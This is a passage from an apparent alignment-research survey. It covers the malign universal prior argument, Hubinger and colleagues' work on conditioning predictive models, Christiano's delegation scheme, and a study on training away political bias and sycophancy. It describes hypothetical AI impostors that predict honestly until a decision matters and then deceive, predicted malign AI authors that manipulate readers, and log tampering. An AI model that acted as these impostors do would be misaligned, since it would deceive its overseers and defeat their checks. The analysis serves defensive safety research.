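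- a simulation of Alice and her immediate surroundings
- a simulation of the whole Earth, with instructions for finding what Alice types
- a simulation of the universe from the beginning of time, with similar instructions
- a simulation of a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, with instructions for finding what Alice types in their simulation

The last could be the shortest, though that seems absurd. Xu shows how a roundabout program can be short with an invented language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to write it in ordinary Python, put it in quotation marks, and repeat characters only in the command that runs the quoted text. Any safety feature that the invented language has and Python lacks then goes unused. A program that simulates a universe with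 capable inhabitants could similarly be a short way to produce Alice's verdicts, with the inhabitants' aims as a side effect.

The argument has six premises.

1. *Length is all that counts.* The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that computes an entire universe can outweigh one that models a single office, because the starting conditions of a universe may be simpler than those of the Earth or a room on it.
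2. *Some short programs produce agents.* Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Depending on the language, people have written it in anything from 6 to 96 bytes. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method for reading off the output would take about 16 bytes together, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.
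3. *Some of those agents discover the prior.* They learn the physics of their universe, notice that it is simple and infer that what happens in it affects the universal prior.
4. *Some of them want to use this influence.* If people elsewhere make decisions with the universal prior, whoever controls its predictions can steer those decisions.
5. *They can control an output.* They work out where a short program would most naturally read data from their universe and place their predictions there. In the Game of Life, this might mean the cells near the initial pattern. They can use many such places at once.
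6. *Their route to the data is short.* The program that contains them reproduces Alice's past verdicts with fewer bits than a direct description of Alice and her log, or not many more.

If all six hold, the best strategy for the agents (the simulated impostor) is to predict Alice correctly until a decision matters to them, and then to predict something else.

The sixth premise is the least obvious. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a breakdown by Wei Dai that makes the comparison explicit. For simplicity, Dai gives the agents' universe the same laws of physics as ours. Each description then has three parts:

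$$\text{real log: } K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{our start}) + K(\text{where our log is})$$

$$\text{simulated log: } K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{their start}) + K(\text{where their copy is})$$

*K* is the length of the shortest description, and each term takes the earlier parts as given. The terms for the laws cancel, and neither starting state need be simpler than the other, so the outcome depends largely on location. Alice's log is one file on one machine on one planet. A program that reads data from our universe could also read it from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so singling out her log takes many bits. The agents simulate only places where someone makes important decisions, so specifying one of their simulations means choosing among far fewer places.

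Xu roughly estimates a related advantage. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and the agents can ignore every universe whose version of the prior gives their own universe little weight. He guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. If only one decision in 1,000 is important enough to try to influence, the agents can narrow their targets by another factor of 1,000. Together, the two factors amount to 30 to 40 bits. Xu adds that the users of the prior could remove much of this advantage by choosing the language at random, for example using very precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate.

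The most valuable decision to influence would be the choice of a goal for a powerful AI. Christiano has discussed using the universal prior to define such a goal if humanity were ever desperate enough. Xu expects the resulting goal would probably represent some simulated universe's values, perhaps with a fraction of human values if agents in different universes bargain with one another.

The impostor's program does not need an instruction to change its behaviour. Hypothesis B from the first section, on which Alice approves everything from 2030, used 30 bits for such an instruction. The impostor's program instead contains a universe that produces agents, and those agents decide when to depart from honest prediction. The program needs extra bits for the change only if that decision is unusual among the agents it might produce. In Christiano's example, a civilization makes the attempt with a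 probability of 1%, which adds about 7 bits.

### The odds for Alice and an impostor

The following lengths are invented, and real ones would be much larger. Suppose the shortest program that contains the real Alice takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest one that contains an impostor takes 1,020. Both programs match every verdict in the log. The odds in favour of Alice are then 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the two disagree about a plan, the predictor gives the impostor's answer a probability of about one in a million, and the company can safely ignore it.

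Now suppose the impostor's program takes only 980 bits. The odds reverse, and the predictor is nearly certain of whatever the impostor says.

In both cases, as with hypotheses A and B in the first section, matching verdicts never change the odds, and the impostor contradicts the log only when it chooses to. Xu guesses a saving of 30 to 40 bits, which would bring the first case close to the second.

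The prior also adds up the weights of impostors. If about a million different programs of 1,020 bits contained agents who all wanted the same answer on the same plan, together they would weigh as much as Alice. One objection is that agents from different universes would want different things, so their influence should cancel out, and they would foresee this and not try. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. And if 100 universes had equal influence, each could make its attempt with a 1% chance and otherwise leave the decision to the others.

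### What the mixture bound guarantees

The universal prior comes with a strong guarantee of accuracy, which seems at first to rule out harmful errors. Sterkenburg proves it for any mixture of hypotheses, and the derivation takes two lines. Let *μ(x)* be the probability that Alice's program gives to the whole log *x*, and let *l* be the program's length, so that its weight is 2⁻ˡ. The mixture's probability ξ(*x*) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and Alice's program supplies one of them. The sum is therefore at least as large as that term:

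$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-l}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + l$$

The left side is the mixture's loss in bits over all the labels, counted as in the previous section. This is called its total log loss. The first term on the right is the total log loss of Alice's program. So the mixture loses at most *l* bits more than it would have lost by using the true program from the start. If Alice's program is 1,000 bits long, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the log becomes.

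Suppose Alice's program predicts every label with certainty. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives her actual verdict a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Over a million verdicts, that is an error rate of at most 0.1%.

The bound limits the total loss but not its timing. Suppose again that the impostor's program takes 980 bits and, for simplicity, that only the impostor and Alice survive the early data. The mixture loses about 980 bits while eliminating everything else. On the day the impostor departs from Alice's verdicts, the mixture gives her real verdict a probability of about one in a million and loses another 20 bits. The total is 1,000 bits, the most the theorem allows. If the real verdict enters the log, the impostor's weight drops to zero and the predictor follows Alice from then on. But the log loss is the same 20 bits whether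 the plan was to change the brand of printer paper or to hand the company's servers to a stranger. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader offers the bound as a reason to trust this kind of induction, and another replies that agents inside the mixture can have excellent average accuracy and still choose when to be wrong.

The bound is weaker still in Christiano's counterfactual loop, because it counts only verdicts that reach the log. If Alice is consulted on one plan in 100,000, a false prediction about a single plan has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of going unchecked. The impostor can't predict which plans will be randomly selected, but the odds strongly favour it anyway. Consulting Alice more often on high-stakes plans would make a false prediction riskier for the impostor, and holding irreversible plans until she has answered would remove most of what it could gain.

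### Limits on computation

The first premise depends on ignoring running time, and no practical predictor can do that. A speed prior penalizes each program for the logarithm of its running time as well as its length. If the impostor's 980-bit program needs 2¹⁰⁰ times as many steps as Alice's, its time penalty is 100 bits larger, which turns its lead of 20 bits into a deficit of 80. An impostor's program would normally be much slower than a direct simulation of Alice's office, because it has to compute a universe until agents evolve, learn physics and simulate her.

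Xu thinks a speed prior might help but gives two reasons for caution. The first is that some universe might produce very fast agents. The second, which he credits to Evan Hubinger, is that a fast program may contain slower ones. For instance, a quick way to solve a classification problem is to search for a neural network and use whatever the search finds. Requiring that network to be fast might make the search take longer. The fastest procedure overall may therefore allow some wasteful computation inside it, which agents could use.

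The writer nostalgebraist raises a deeper difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The argument requires the agents to look for places where someone uses the universal prior. But they live in a computable universe, where nobody can compute it, so they can't simulate its use exactly and, on this view, can't reason about it well enough to exploit their influence over it. They can at most study computable methods that resemble it. Anyone who designs such a method for real use will want answers quickly and will favour fast programs. That gives little weight to slow universes full of agents, so on this view the agents have no influence over the practical methods.

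The agents also face a self-reference problem. To see what a distant predictor will do, they must simulate it as it runs their own universe, in which they are simulating the predictor, and so on. Each layer runs slower than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment may already be in their past. The post says they might skip ahead by inference, but they would then need to forecast a foreign world over an extremely long period.

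A commenter on the post argues that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. An expert who is one of a government's ten advisers can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit the other advisers' weaknesses, without simulating the government. The commenter adds that real learning algorithms are less efficient than they could be, so they may find a better predictor inside themselves, and that predictor may have aims. The post's author replies that this kind of approximation needs checking. In some physical systems a tiny effect, such as the thin layer of slow air next to a wing, changes the behaviour of the whole, and a theory that omits it is badly wrong. He suspects that treating the agents as if they could compute the prior exactly is an error of this kind.

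The comments on Wyeth's post reach a similar point by a different argument. One reader suggests a version of induction that any sufficiently large computer could run. It considers only programs under a set length and running time, and it still satisfies the mixture bound relative to any predictor that is fast enough. Another replies that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating physics takes so much computation. The method would then work by finding some cleverer prediction algorithm inside its space of programs, and the bound doesn't constrain that algorithm's goals. This seems right. A limit on computation makes the original story about simulated universes much less plausible, but it doesn't show that every program left in the mixture is harmless.

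### Which description is shorter

Even with unlimited computation, the impostor needs a description short enough to compete. Michael Cohen disputes this in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and Christiano answers him there at length.

Cohen objects that the agents cannot see what their universe outputs. In the standard picture, a program does its work on one set of tapes and writes results on a separate tape that it never reads back. The agents exist on the work tapes, so they may understand their physics completely and still know almost nothing about which events produce output or whether a given event writes a 0 or a 1. He argues that no amount of intelligence would help them guess.

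Christiano replies that the agents' signal only has to be easier for a program to read than Alice's log. In the Game of Life, a hard drive on a distant planet would be a jumble of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need long instructions to read the magnetic state of one part of it. The agents can build something far easier to read, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter or a stream of particles at unprecedented energies. To keep 0 and 1 from being confused, they would write out the entire log so far, followed by the verdict they want. A program that read their signal with the digits swapped would get all the past verdicts wrong and drop out of the mixture.

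Cohen's stronger argument is that a rival program can save as many bits as the agents do without containing any agents. The program takes the universal prior and keeps only strings that matter to decision-makers in important worlds. It would find Alice's log in as few bits as the agents do, and it has no motive to mislead anyone. Cohen gives his best guess for how many bits each step takes, and the range where he thinks that guess would probably fall after another hour of thought.

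| What the program has to specify | Cohen's guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The universe has not yet produced any output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to predict data that matter to decision-makers | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to depart from the truth later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| *Rival program without agents* | 30 bits | 18–100 |

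The five steps for the agents add up to 96 bits, so the rival would be 66 bits shorter and outweigh them by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁹. During the exchange, Cohen lowers his guess for the third step to 25 bits, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

Christiano disputes both sides of the comparison. It assigns 20 bits to the agents' last two steps together, which implies that one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior. He finds that fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thinks the rival program is harder to write than Cohen allows, because it has to define an important prediction. A program that contains agents can search for any pattern that is easy to describe, and the agents can build that pattern as a beacon. He expects almost any way of specifying "important prediction" to have a simpler counterpart that agents could construct on purpose.

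Neither man can measure these quantities. Cohen's range for the third step alone spans 132 bits, and 20 bits are enough to change the odds by a factor of a million. The two men disagree about whether "a prediction that matters" is a simpler idea than "a signal that somebody made easy to find", and people with similar training can reasonably differ about that.

Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously after conversations with other researchers, but he still lists many conditions that must hold for it to work. The agents' universe has to be simple and evolve intelligent life soon enough that specifying the right moment takes little information. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and must care strongly about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes whom they cannot fully simulate. The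 people who use the prior must also be able to reason about the agents, or they won't respond to them usefully.

He adds that the impostor hypothesis should lose weight over time. It takes bits to specify when an intervention happens, and only so many moments have short descriptions, so fewer of them remain as the years pass without interference. Dai replies that the agents could stop each simulation after its intervention and start another from a later point in untouched history, so there would still be simulations that match the data so far. Wyeth concedes that the hypothesis would lose weight slowly in any case, and that fear of interference could affect predictions for many years, especially around important decisions. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

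### An argument without Solomonoff induction

Some researchers think these details about programs and tapes are irrelevant. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that Solomonoff induction is not "particularly load-bearing" and replaces it with a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. In its example, humanity faces territorial demands from an alien civilization and asks the oracle whether the President, ten years later, would approve of having gone to war. By any normal calculation, the answer is yes. Then the oracle considers Nick Bostrom's simulation argument and wonders whether it is probably in a simulation.

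If the oracle concludes that it is being simulated, its honest forecast depends on what the simulators will do next. Someone who wanted humanity to give in could run many simulations in which the President comes to regret the war. The oracle in the real world can't distinguish its situation from the simulated ones, so it predicts regret. It doesn't need an enormous computer to reach this conclusion, only the ability to think about who might be simulating it and why.

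Alice's predictor would go wrong in the same way. If it assigns a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, it will predict what the simulators will have their version of Alice type. This simulated Alice types what the real Alice would when the plan is ordinary, but may type something else when the plan matters to the simulators.

A review published under Xu's post lists three conditions that it considers sufficient for the problem to arise. The system favours simple explanations, it can reason well enough to estimate what other civilizations are like, and its hypotheses are about its own observations rather than the world as a whole. The review calls the last property "cartesian". A theory of physics alone doesn't determine which observations a cartesian system should expect. The system also needs rules that connect the physics to its own inputs, and specifying those rules takes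 extra bits. A simulation built around the system's point of view supplies them in fewer bits. The review concludes that simple measures such as a speed prior won't be enough, and that a robust defence probably requires systems that are not cartesian.

Wyeth had earlier defended the universal prior as a form of good reasoning. If good reasoning shows that one is probably in a simulation, he argued, then acting on that conclusion is not a mistake, and there has been no attack. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. People know that anything that makes inferences about the universe is part of it. Without that knowledge, the fact that the data come from a robot's sensors needs a special explanation, and "someone built a simulation around this robot" can look like a good one. He compares this to proving God's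 existence from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock.

Another reader of Xu's post doubts that a well-designed AI would act on the simulation hypothesis, since ordinary people hear the simulation argument without trying to please the simulators. He argues that human motives attach far more strongly to concrete things, such as a family member in the room, than to abstract hypotheses. An AI could also notice when a plan looks good under one hypothesis and terrible under another, and stop to ask its supervisor. The reviewer answers that people do act against their immediate feelings when they are confident enough, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open. An AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything, and if it tolerated any conflict, the simulation hypothesis might still guide its actions because a cartesian system assigns that hypothesis an astronomically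 higher probability. The reader replies that he can't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, since he would always doubt whether he should be reasoning that way at all.

That doubt protects a person with settled goals better than it protects a predictor. Someone who already knows what they want can reason that their choices matter far more if they are not in a simulation, and so act as if they are not in one. Alice's system, however, is supposed to learn what to do from her verdicts. If the predictor's leading hypothesis is that a simulation produced those verdicts, then under that hypothesis the simulated Alice is the person whose judgment it has to predict. An instruction to disregard simulations would help, but the designers would have to define "simulation" in terms that can be applied to the predictor's hypotheses.

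### Networks trained by gradient descent

Today's predictors are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Sterkenburg notes that several recent papers use Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning, one of which describes it as a foundation for "an ideal universal prediction system", but he has reservations about using it as an ideal for machine learning. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same malign-prior argument to neural networks and expects their implicit prior to generalize catastrophically as well. Neither Xu nor Wyeth cites an experiment in support.

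The work on Occam's razor in deep networks, which the first section used to define description length, supports at most one part of the argument, that training prefers simple functions. The impostor would have no advantage without this preference, but the preference is not evidence that training would find a function with agents in it.

Two features of trained networks count against the literal version of the story. A network performs a limited number of operations for each output, so it cannot simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve, however short the program would be. And gradient descent reaches a solution through a series of small changes, most of which must reduce the error, rather than by searching through all programs in order of length. A simulated universe would not reduce the error until its inhabitants learned to imitate Alice, so no such series of changes would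 lead to it.

Neither feature excludes Matolcsi's version, which requires only that a network can reason about simulations and that this reasoning affects its predictions. An experimenter could test for this by giving a model evidence that it is in a simulation, or that a particular verdict will decide something important, and checking whether its prediction of Alice changes. Testing accuracy on ordinary plans would not detect an impostor, because an impostor has an incentive to get those right.

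## Which hypothetical person is being asked

Suppose training has gone well, and the predictor models Alice herself rather than the log or an impostor. In Christiano's protocol, a random draw still sends her only about one plan in 100,000. She gives no verdict on the rest, so the predictor has to estimate what she would say if consulted. The prediction then depends on how the designers specify the situation of this hypothetical Alice.

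### Conditioning and intervening

The designers could put the question in at least three ways:

- Given that the coin lands heads, what is Alice's verdict?
- Given that a reply to this plan appears in the log, what is the reply?
- If someone put the plan in front of Alice, whether or not anyone would normally have done so, what would her verdict be?

The questions about the coin and the log condition on an event. The predictor considers only the possible worlds in which the event happens, weighted by their probability. This changes its estimates of both the event's possible causes and its effects. Showing Alice the plan regardless is an intervention, which changes only the effects and leaves everything earlier as it was.

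The difference matters whenever consultations happen for a reason. Suppose the company has no coin, and Alice mostly reviews plans that an employee has complained about. Employees complain about 5% of plans, and she reviews 80% of those and 1% of the rest. When she reviews a plan, she rejects it 90% of the time if it drew a complaint and 10% of the time if it didn't. A predictor that can't see the complaints but conditions on a review will infer an 81% chance that someone complained, and so a 75% chance of rejection. If an intervention makes her review the plan, the chance of a complaint stays at 5%, and the chance of rejection is only 14%. Both figures are correct, but the 75% applies to a plan that somebody had a reason to show Alice, and the 14% to a plan that nobody singled out.

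With a random coin, both methods give 14%. The toss shares no causes with the plan, the complaints or Alice's mood, so conditioning on heads adds no information about the world before the toss. The Alice who sees the plan after heads has the same past as the Alice who doesn't see it after tails, so she is about as close to the real Alice as a hypothetical person can be.

Intervening without a coin is harder to define. The designers would have to specify how the plan reaches her, since she might find it on her desk after a holiday, or a colleague might wake her at 3 a.m. to read it. The predictor would also need a model of what causes what, and the designers can't use the log to test that model unless somebody occasionally carries out the intervention, which the coin is in effect a way of doing.

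### When a reply appears in the log

Conditioning on a reply can look like a harmless shortcut, because a reply normally appears only when the company has consulted Alice. The following illustration shows how it goes wrong. Suppose false log entries occur with probability one in a million per decision. A bug might copy an old verdict to the wrong row, or an intruder might type one in. If *r* is the consultation rate and *f* is the rate of false entries, and both are small, then

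$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{reply}) \approx \frac{r}{r+f}$$

Over a billion decisions, this gives the following counts.

| Consultation rate | Genuine replies | False entries | Share of replies that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

At Christiano's rate of 1 in 100,000, the predictor gives Alice 91% of the weight and the source of the false entries 9%. At 1 in 100 million, Alice's weight falls to about 1%, so the predictor predicts almost nothing except false entries, even if its model of Alice is perfect. A better predictor wouldn't help, because 1% is the right answer to the question the designers asked. The designers also have an incentive to lower the rate, since a company that trusts its predictor will want to take up less of Alice's time.

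If the false entries are random glitches, the predictions turn into noise. An intruder is worse because the system acts on its prediction for every plan. Somebody who tampers with one decision in a million could control nearly all decisions.

Conditioning on the coin landing heads avoids this. After heads, the company consults Alice, and a false entry replaces her reply about once in a million times. False entries are no more common after heads than after tails, so about 99.9999% of the replies recorded after heads are genuine, whether heads comes up once in 100,000 tosses or once in 100 million.

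That reasoning assumes that nothing that produces false entries can influence or foresee the coin toss. An intruder who could see the tosses would tamper only after heads, since the predictor learns from those decisions. The reasoning also assumes that heads reliably leads to consulting Alice herself, not an assistant who answers in her name. The coin toss doesn't help with faults in recording genuine replies, such as the ampersand bug.

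The predictor also has to condition on the coin itself rather than on a record of it. If the software wrongly records heads once in a million tosses, the formula above applies, with false heads in place of false entries. At a consultation rate of 1 in 100 million, about 99% of the recorded heads would be errors, so a predictor that conditioned on the record would mostly predict what happens after a recording error.

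### A model of the world behind a camera

The gap between the coin and its record exists for any model that learns from data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could safely use a very capable predictor if they can't find out what it knows beyond its predictions. They treat a large language model as a model of the world seen through a "camera", meaning whatever turns the world into training data. For a language model, the camera includes the people who write text, the websites that publish it, and the developers who collect and filter it. For Alice's predictor, it is her keyboard, the logging software and the script that prepares the labels.

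To predict what the camera will show, the model needs to represent parts of the world that the camera doesn't show directly. A prompt acts as an observation. The model infers which states of the world would have produced it and predicts what the camera would show next. Users can therefore condition only on observations, such as "the log shows heads", not directly on facts, such as "the coin landed heads". Hubinger and colleagues call these conditions observation conditionals.

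The model's inferences also depend on how much information it has. In one of their examples, a model is given the fact that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. So if a company upgrades its predictor and keeps the same prompt, the new predictor may describe a person in different circumstances.

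Hubinger and colleagues hope to get useful work from such a model by having it predict what people would write in favourable conditions. Their main example is research on AI alignment. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay that opened with the claim that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model produced text that at least appeared to attempt one. But the prompt selects for documents presented as containing a solution, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt.

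They worry most that the predicted text will have an AI as its author. Their analogy is an exceptionally strong game of chess, which exceptional humans would have played in 1990 but computers would almost certainly have played by 2022. As AI improves, asking for impressive work increasingly means asking for an AI's work. They also found that an earlier GPT-3.5 model ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because that model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which they note may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

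Alice's company could run into the same problem by accident. Suppose it asks the predictor what verdict, with detailed reasons, Alice will log ten minutes after a 10,000-page plan arrives. Nobody reads that fast, so if such an entry did appear in the log, an AI probably wrote it. An accurate predictor will therefore give that AI's verdict under Alice's name.

If the predicted author is a powerful AI with harmful aims, its text may manipulate whoever reads it. This can happen even if no such AI exists and the predictor isn't especially intelligent. The predictor only has to give some probability to such an AI being the author and make a reasonable guess at what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would, and it would be unwise to take that person's advice.

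### How improbable a request can be

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a conditional can be too improbable to be safe. Let *m* be the probability, by the model's own estimate, that a hidden AI already exists and would fake whatever observation the user conditions on. Let *q* be the probability that people would produce the observation in the ordinary way. When both are small, the hidden AI's share of the prediction is about *m*/(*m* + *q*), the same form as the formula for Alice's log. With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for *m* and 1 in a million for *q*, that share is about 99%. If the AI would fake only some observations, *m* is smaller and users can safely condition on less likely observations.

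They consider many ways to keep the prediction on human authors, and find a weakness in each.

| Proposal | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | Nobody knows how to formally verify most useful outputs, and the checker may have flaws |
| Predict only the near future | Great progress in a short time is itself improbable, which favours an AI author |
| Condition on an event that slows AI, such as the loss of chip factories or a nuclear war | An AI that already exists could have faked the evidence of that event |
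| Train only on older data and predict up to the present | The model loses recent data and can't draw on future progress |
| Condition on a past that differs from the real one | The model knows what really happened and may infer fiction or manipulation |
| Condition on developers having used a safer method to build AI | Somebody has to know which methods are safer |
| Ask the model which conditionals to use | That answer also needs a trustworthy author |
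| Split the work among many short predictions | Each extra prediction may add another chance of a deceptive author, and feeding results back in makes the scenario less probable |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Any text that slips through breaks the pattern, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants |
| Ask for nothing beyond what people could do | This limits how capable the system can be |

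The last proposal suits Alice's company better than a research laboratory, because the company only wants verdicts that Alice could give. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a practical way to apply it. Users would list conditionals from most to least probable, measure the results as they go down the list, and stop when the results no longer improve, since going further would only add risk. They think careful conditioning might work up to the level some conceivable group of people could achieve, but not beyond it.

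They also discuss a device much like Christiano's coin, for a different reason. A prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall may lead people to sell, and so cause the fall. To remove this influence, people could commit in advance to ignore the predictor's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain number, and then ask the predictor what happens in that case.

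Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this device. The model can observe only the generator's apparent output, so it may infer that somebody tampered with the generator. Other AI systems may still act on what they expect the predictor to have said. People in the predicted world will also have seen something extremely unlikely happen, so they could suspect that they are in a simulation and behave differently. If the AI makes a million decisions a day, a rate of 1 in 100 million means that the company contacts Alice about once every 100 days, and she might wonder why it is suddenly asking her opinion. At 1 in 100,000, it contacts her about ten times a day, so she has no reason to be suspicious.

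If a model already assigns a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, no prompt can fix the problem, because a simulation could contain any observation the user specifies. The malign-prior argument applies to a model that considers every possible source for its data. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that treats its camera as a particular physical device, because such a model would have no reason to predict what a simulated copy of the camera shows. They think researchers will probably need tools for examining a model's internals to confirm which kind training has produced.

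### Delegating to tomorrow's self

An earlier scheme is meant to reach a wiser judge through a long chain of people, each close to the one before, without asking about a very strange world. The scheme, a new version of indirect normativity, appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows about the world, including things its questioners can't check. The appendix assumes a solution for "narrow" questions, which already make sense to the person asking and have a clear answer. "Did I eat today?" is a narrow question, unlike "Was the century a good one?" For Alice, the scheme would work as follows.

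1. The AI considers many possible actions. Each leads to a possible world, and most of these worlds contain a version of Alice as she would be tomorrow.
2. Alice asks narrow questions about what happened to each version and chooses the one she would most trust to make decisions. If one of them missed a meal and another didn't, she will probably prefer the one who ate. She can also choose somebody else.
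3. The AI predicts whom the chosen Alice would choose in turn, and it repeats this many times.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Today's Alice only has to judge what happens over the next day or so. Later delegates, who have had time to learn, judge the long-run consequences. Small mistakes could add up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues accept this because people already run the same risk. What someone does today affects who they will be tomorrow, and that person makes the next choices.

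The AI couldn't predict distant delegates in any detail, and Christiano and colleagues don't think it would have to. It could instead keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy and compatible with gathering resources, and that both the AI and the people reason sensibly about the process.

A chosen delegate may have changed in ways that Alice can't detect with narrow questions. In an example from the appendix, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make them devote their life to paperclips five years later. Nothing in their history looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing that person with versions who saw other advertisements and whose lives look equally good. Nearly all of those versions think a world full of paperclips would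 be bad, so the AI can treat the original person as an exception.

But the version of Alice who differs from the rest is sometimes the one to trust. Suppose people think clearly only in air close to the usual composition, and slowly go mad in most other mixtures. If the AI compares many possible atmospheres, most versions of Alice will be mad, and the sane one will look like the product of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions similar to those people are adapted to. This seems sensible, but somebody then has to decide which differences between versions of Alice matter, and asking narrow questions doesn't settle that.

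The scheme also needs answers to complicated conditional questions, such as what Alice would say next week if the AI took one action now and another one later. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure whether it is reasonable to ask this of an AI. They think it's plausible only because any system that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

### People who learn that they are hypothetical

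A reader later asked Christiano what the new scheme gained over his 2012 formalization, in which a mathematically specified person reflects in a hypothetical environment. Christiano answered that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The old version also relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach different or worse conclusions. The new version needs only fairly easy predictions about people, along with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell from their surroundings that they were one of the people defining the AI's goal.

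The reader doubted that the people in the chain would be so ordinary. Each delegate picks a favourite from many possible worlds, so the chain might end in a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can pursue power by predicting only likely futures, so it may be bad at predicting people in unlikely ones. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will really exist. He was wary of stranger ones because they are hard to predict and might behave oddly. The scheme needs realistic delegates, but its steps don't guarantee them. Alice prefers the version of herself to whom the best things happened, and that version may well live in an improbable world.

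The reader also asked how the final delegate, who will be busy with their own life, could give an opinion about today's decision. The AI could predict what a copy of them would say after hearing about Alice's situation in a virtual environment, but the copy would then know it wasn't in the real world. Christiano's answer was to ask each person only what they want for their own future. If the AI can't provide what they want because it failed to do something earlier, such as gather enough resources, it treats that as a reason to choose a different action today. The people asked never learn that their answers affect today's decision.

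He conceded that the strong form of this probably can't work. Delegates who become wise enough to see that something in their past went badly may keep quiet about it, because admitting it would lead the AI to choose a future without them. More generally, people may look for signs that a future is their own and favour it for that reason. The AI would then gain little by preparing well, since the people in each future would approve of that future anyway.

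To prevent a related problem, the appendix proposes having people judge worlds they don't live in, so that the AI can't improve a world's score by making its inhabitants easy to please. Christiano saw no way to restore the AI's incentive to prepare without giving up this protection. He thought this difficulty was worse in many other proposals for defining values.

The single coin toss avoids most of this. An Alice who sees a plan after heads has no stake in whether the coin landed heads, and her verdict doesn't determine whether she will exist. But she is no wiser than the real Alice, and the purpose of the delegation scheme is to find someone wiser.

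### An ideal evaluator who is nobody in particular

Designers could also describe a better judge in words and rely on the model to infer the rest. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a label to each training example that describes who or what evaluated it. The model learns how the behaviour that scores well varies with the evaluator. In deployment, the label describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training.

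In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on biased answers to political questions. An AI model had written the answers from four editorial viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version was trained with the correct viewpoint label on each example, a second with no labels, and a third with shuffled labels that didn't match the answers. The researchers then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. For this test, they gave the version trained with correct labels a new one, "UNBIASED", with a one-line description of an evaluator who treats all perspectives with equal rigour.

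The second experiment tested flattery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. The higher the percentage, the more reward the model got for telling the user that a wrong answer was right. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and deployment used 0%.

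| Result | Correct labels | No labels | Shuffled labels | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 64.8% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums called correct | 21.6% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on the sums | 73.8% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the results with shuffled labels show that adding text to the prompt wasn't enough. In the political test, though, the correct labels restored a little under half of the even-handedness lost through biased training. The untrained model was the most even-handed, but it also refused to answer more often. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

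On arithmetic, six of the nine runs learned to follow the labels, while the other three stayed about as flattering as the original model. In each column of the table, the error rate and the accuracy total between 95% and 100%, so the error rate appears to be a share of all the problems. Half the users' answers were wrong, so a model that agreed with every answer would score about 50% on both measures, and the original model came close to doing that.

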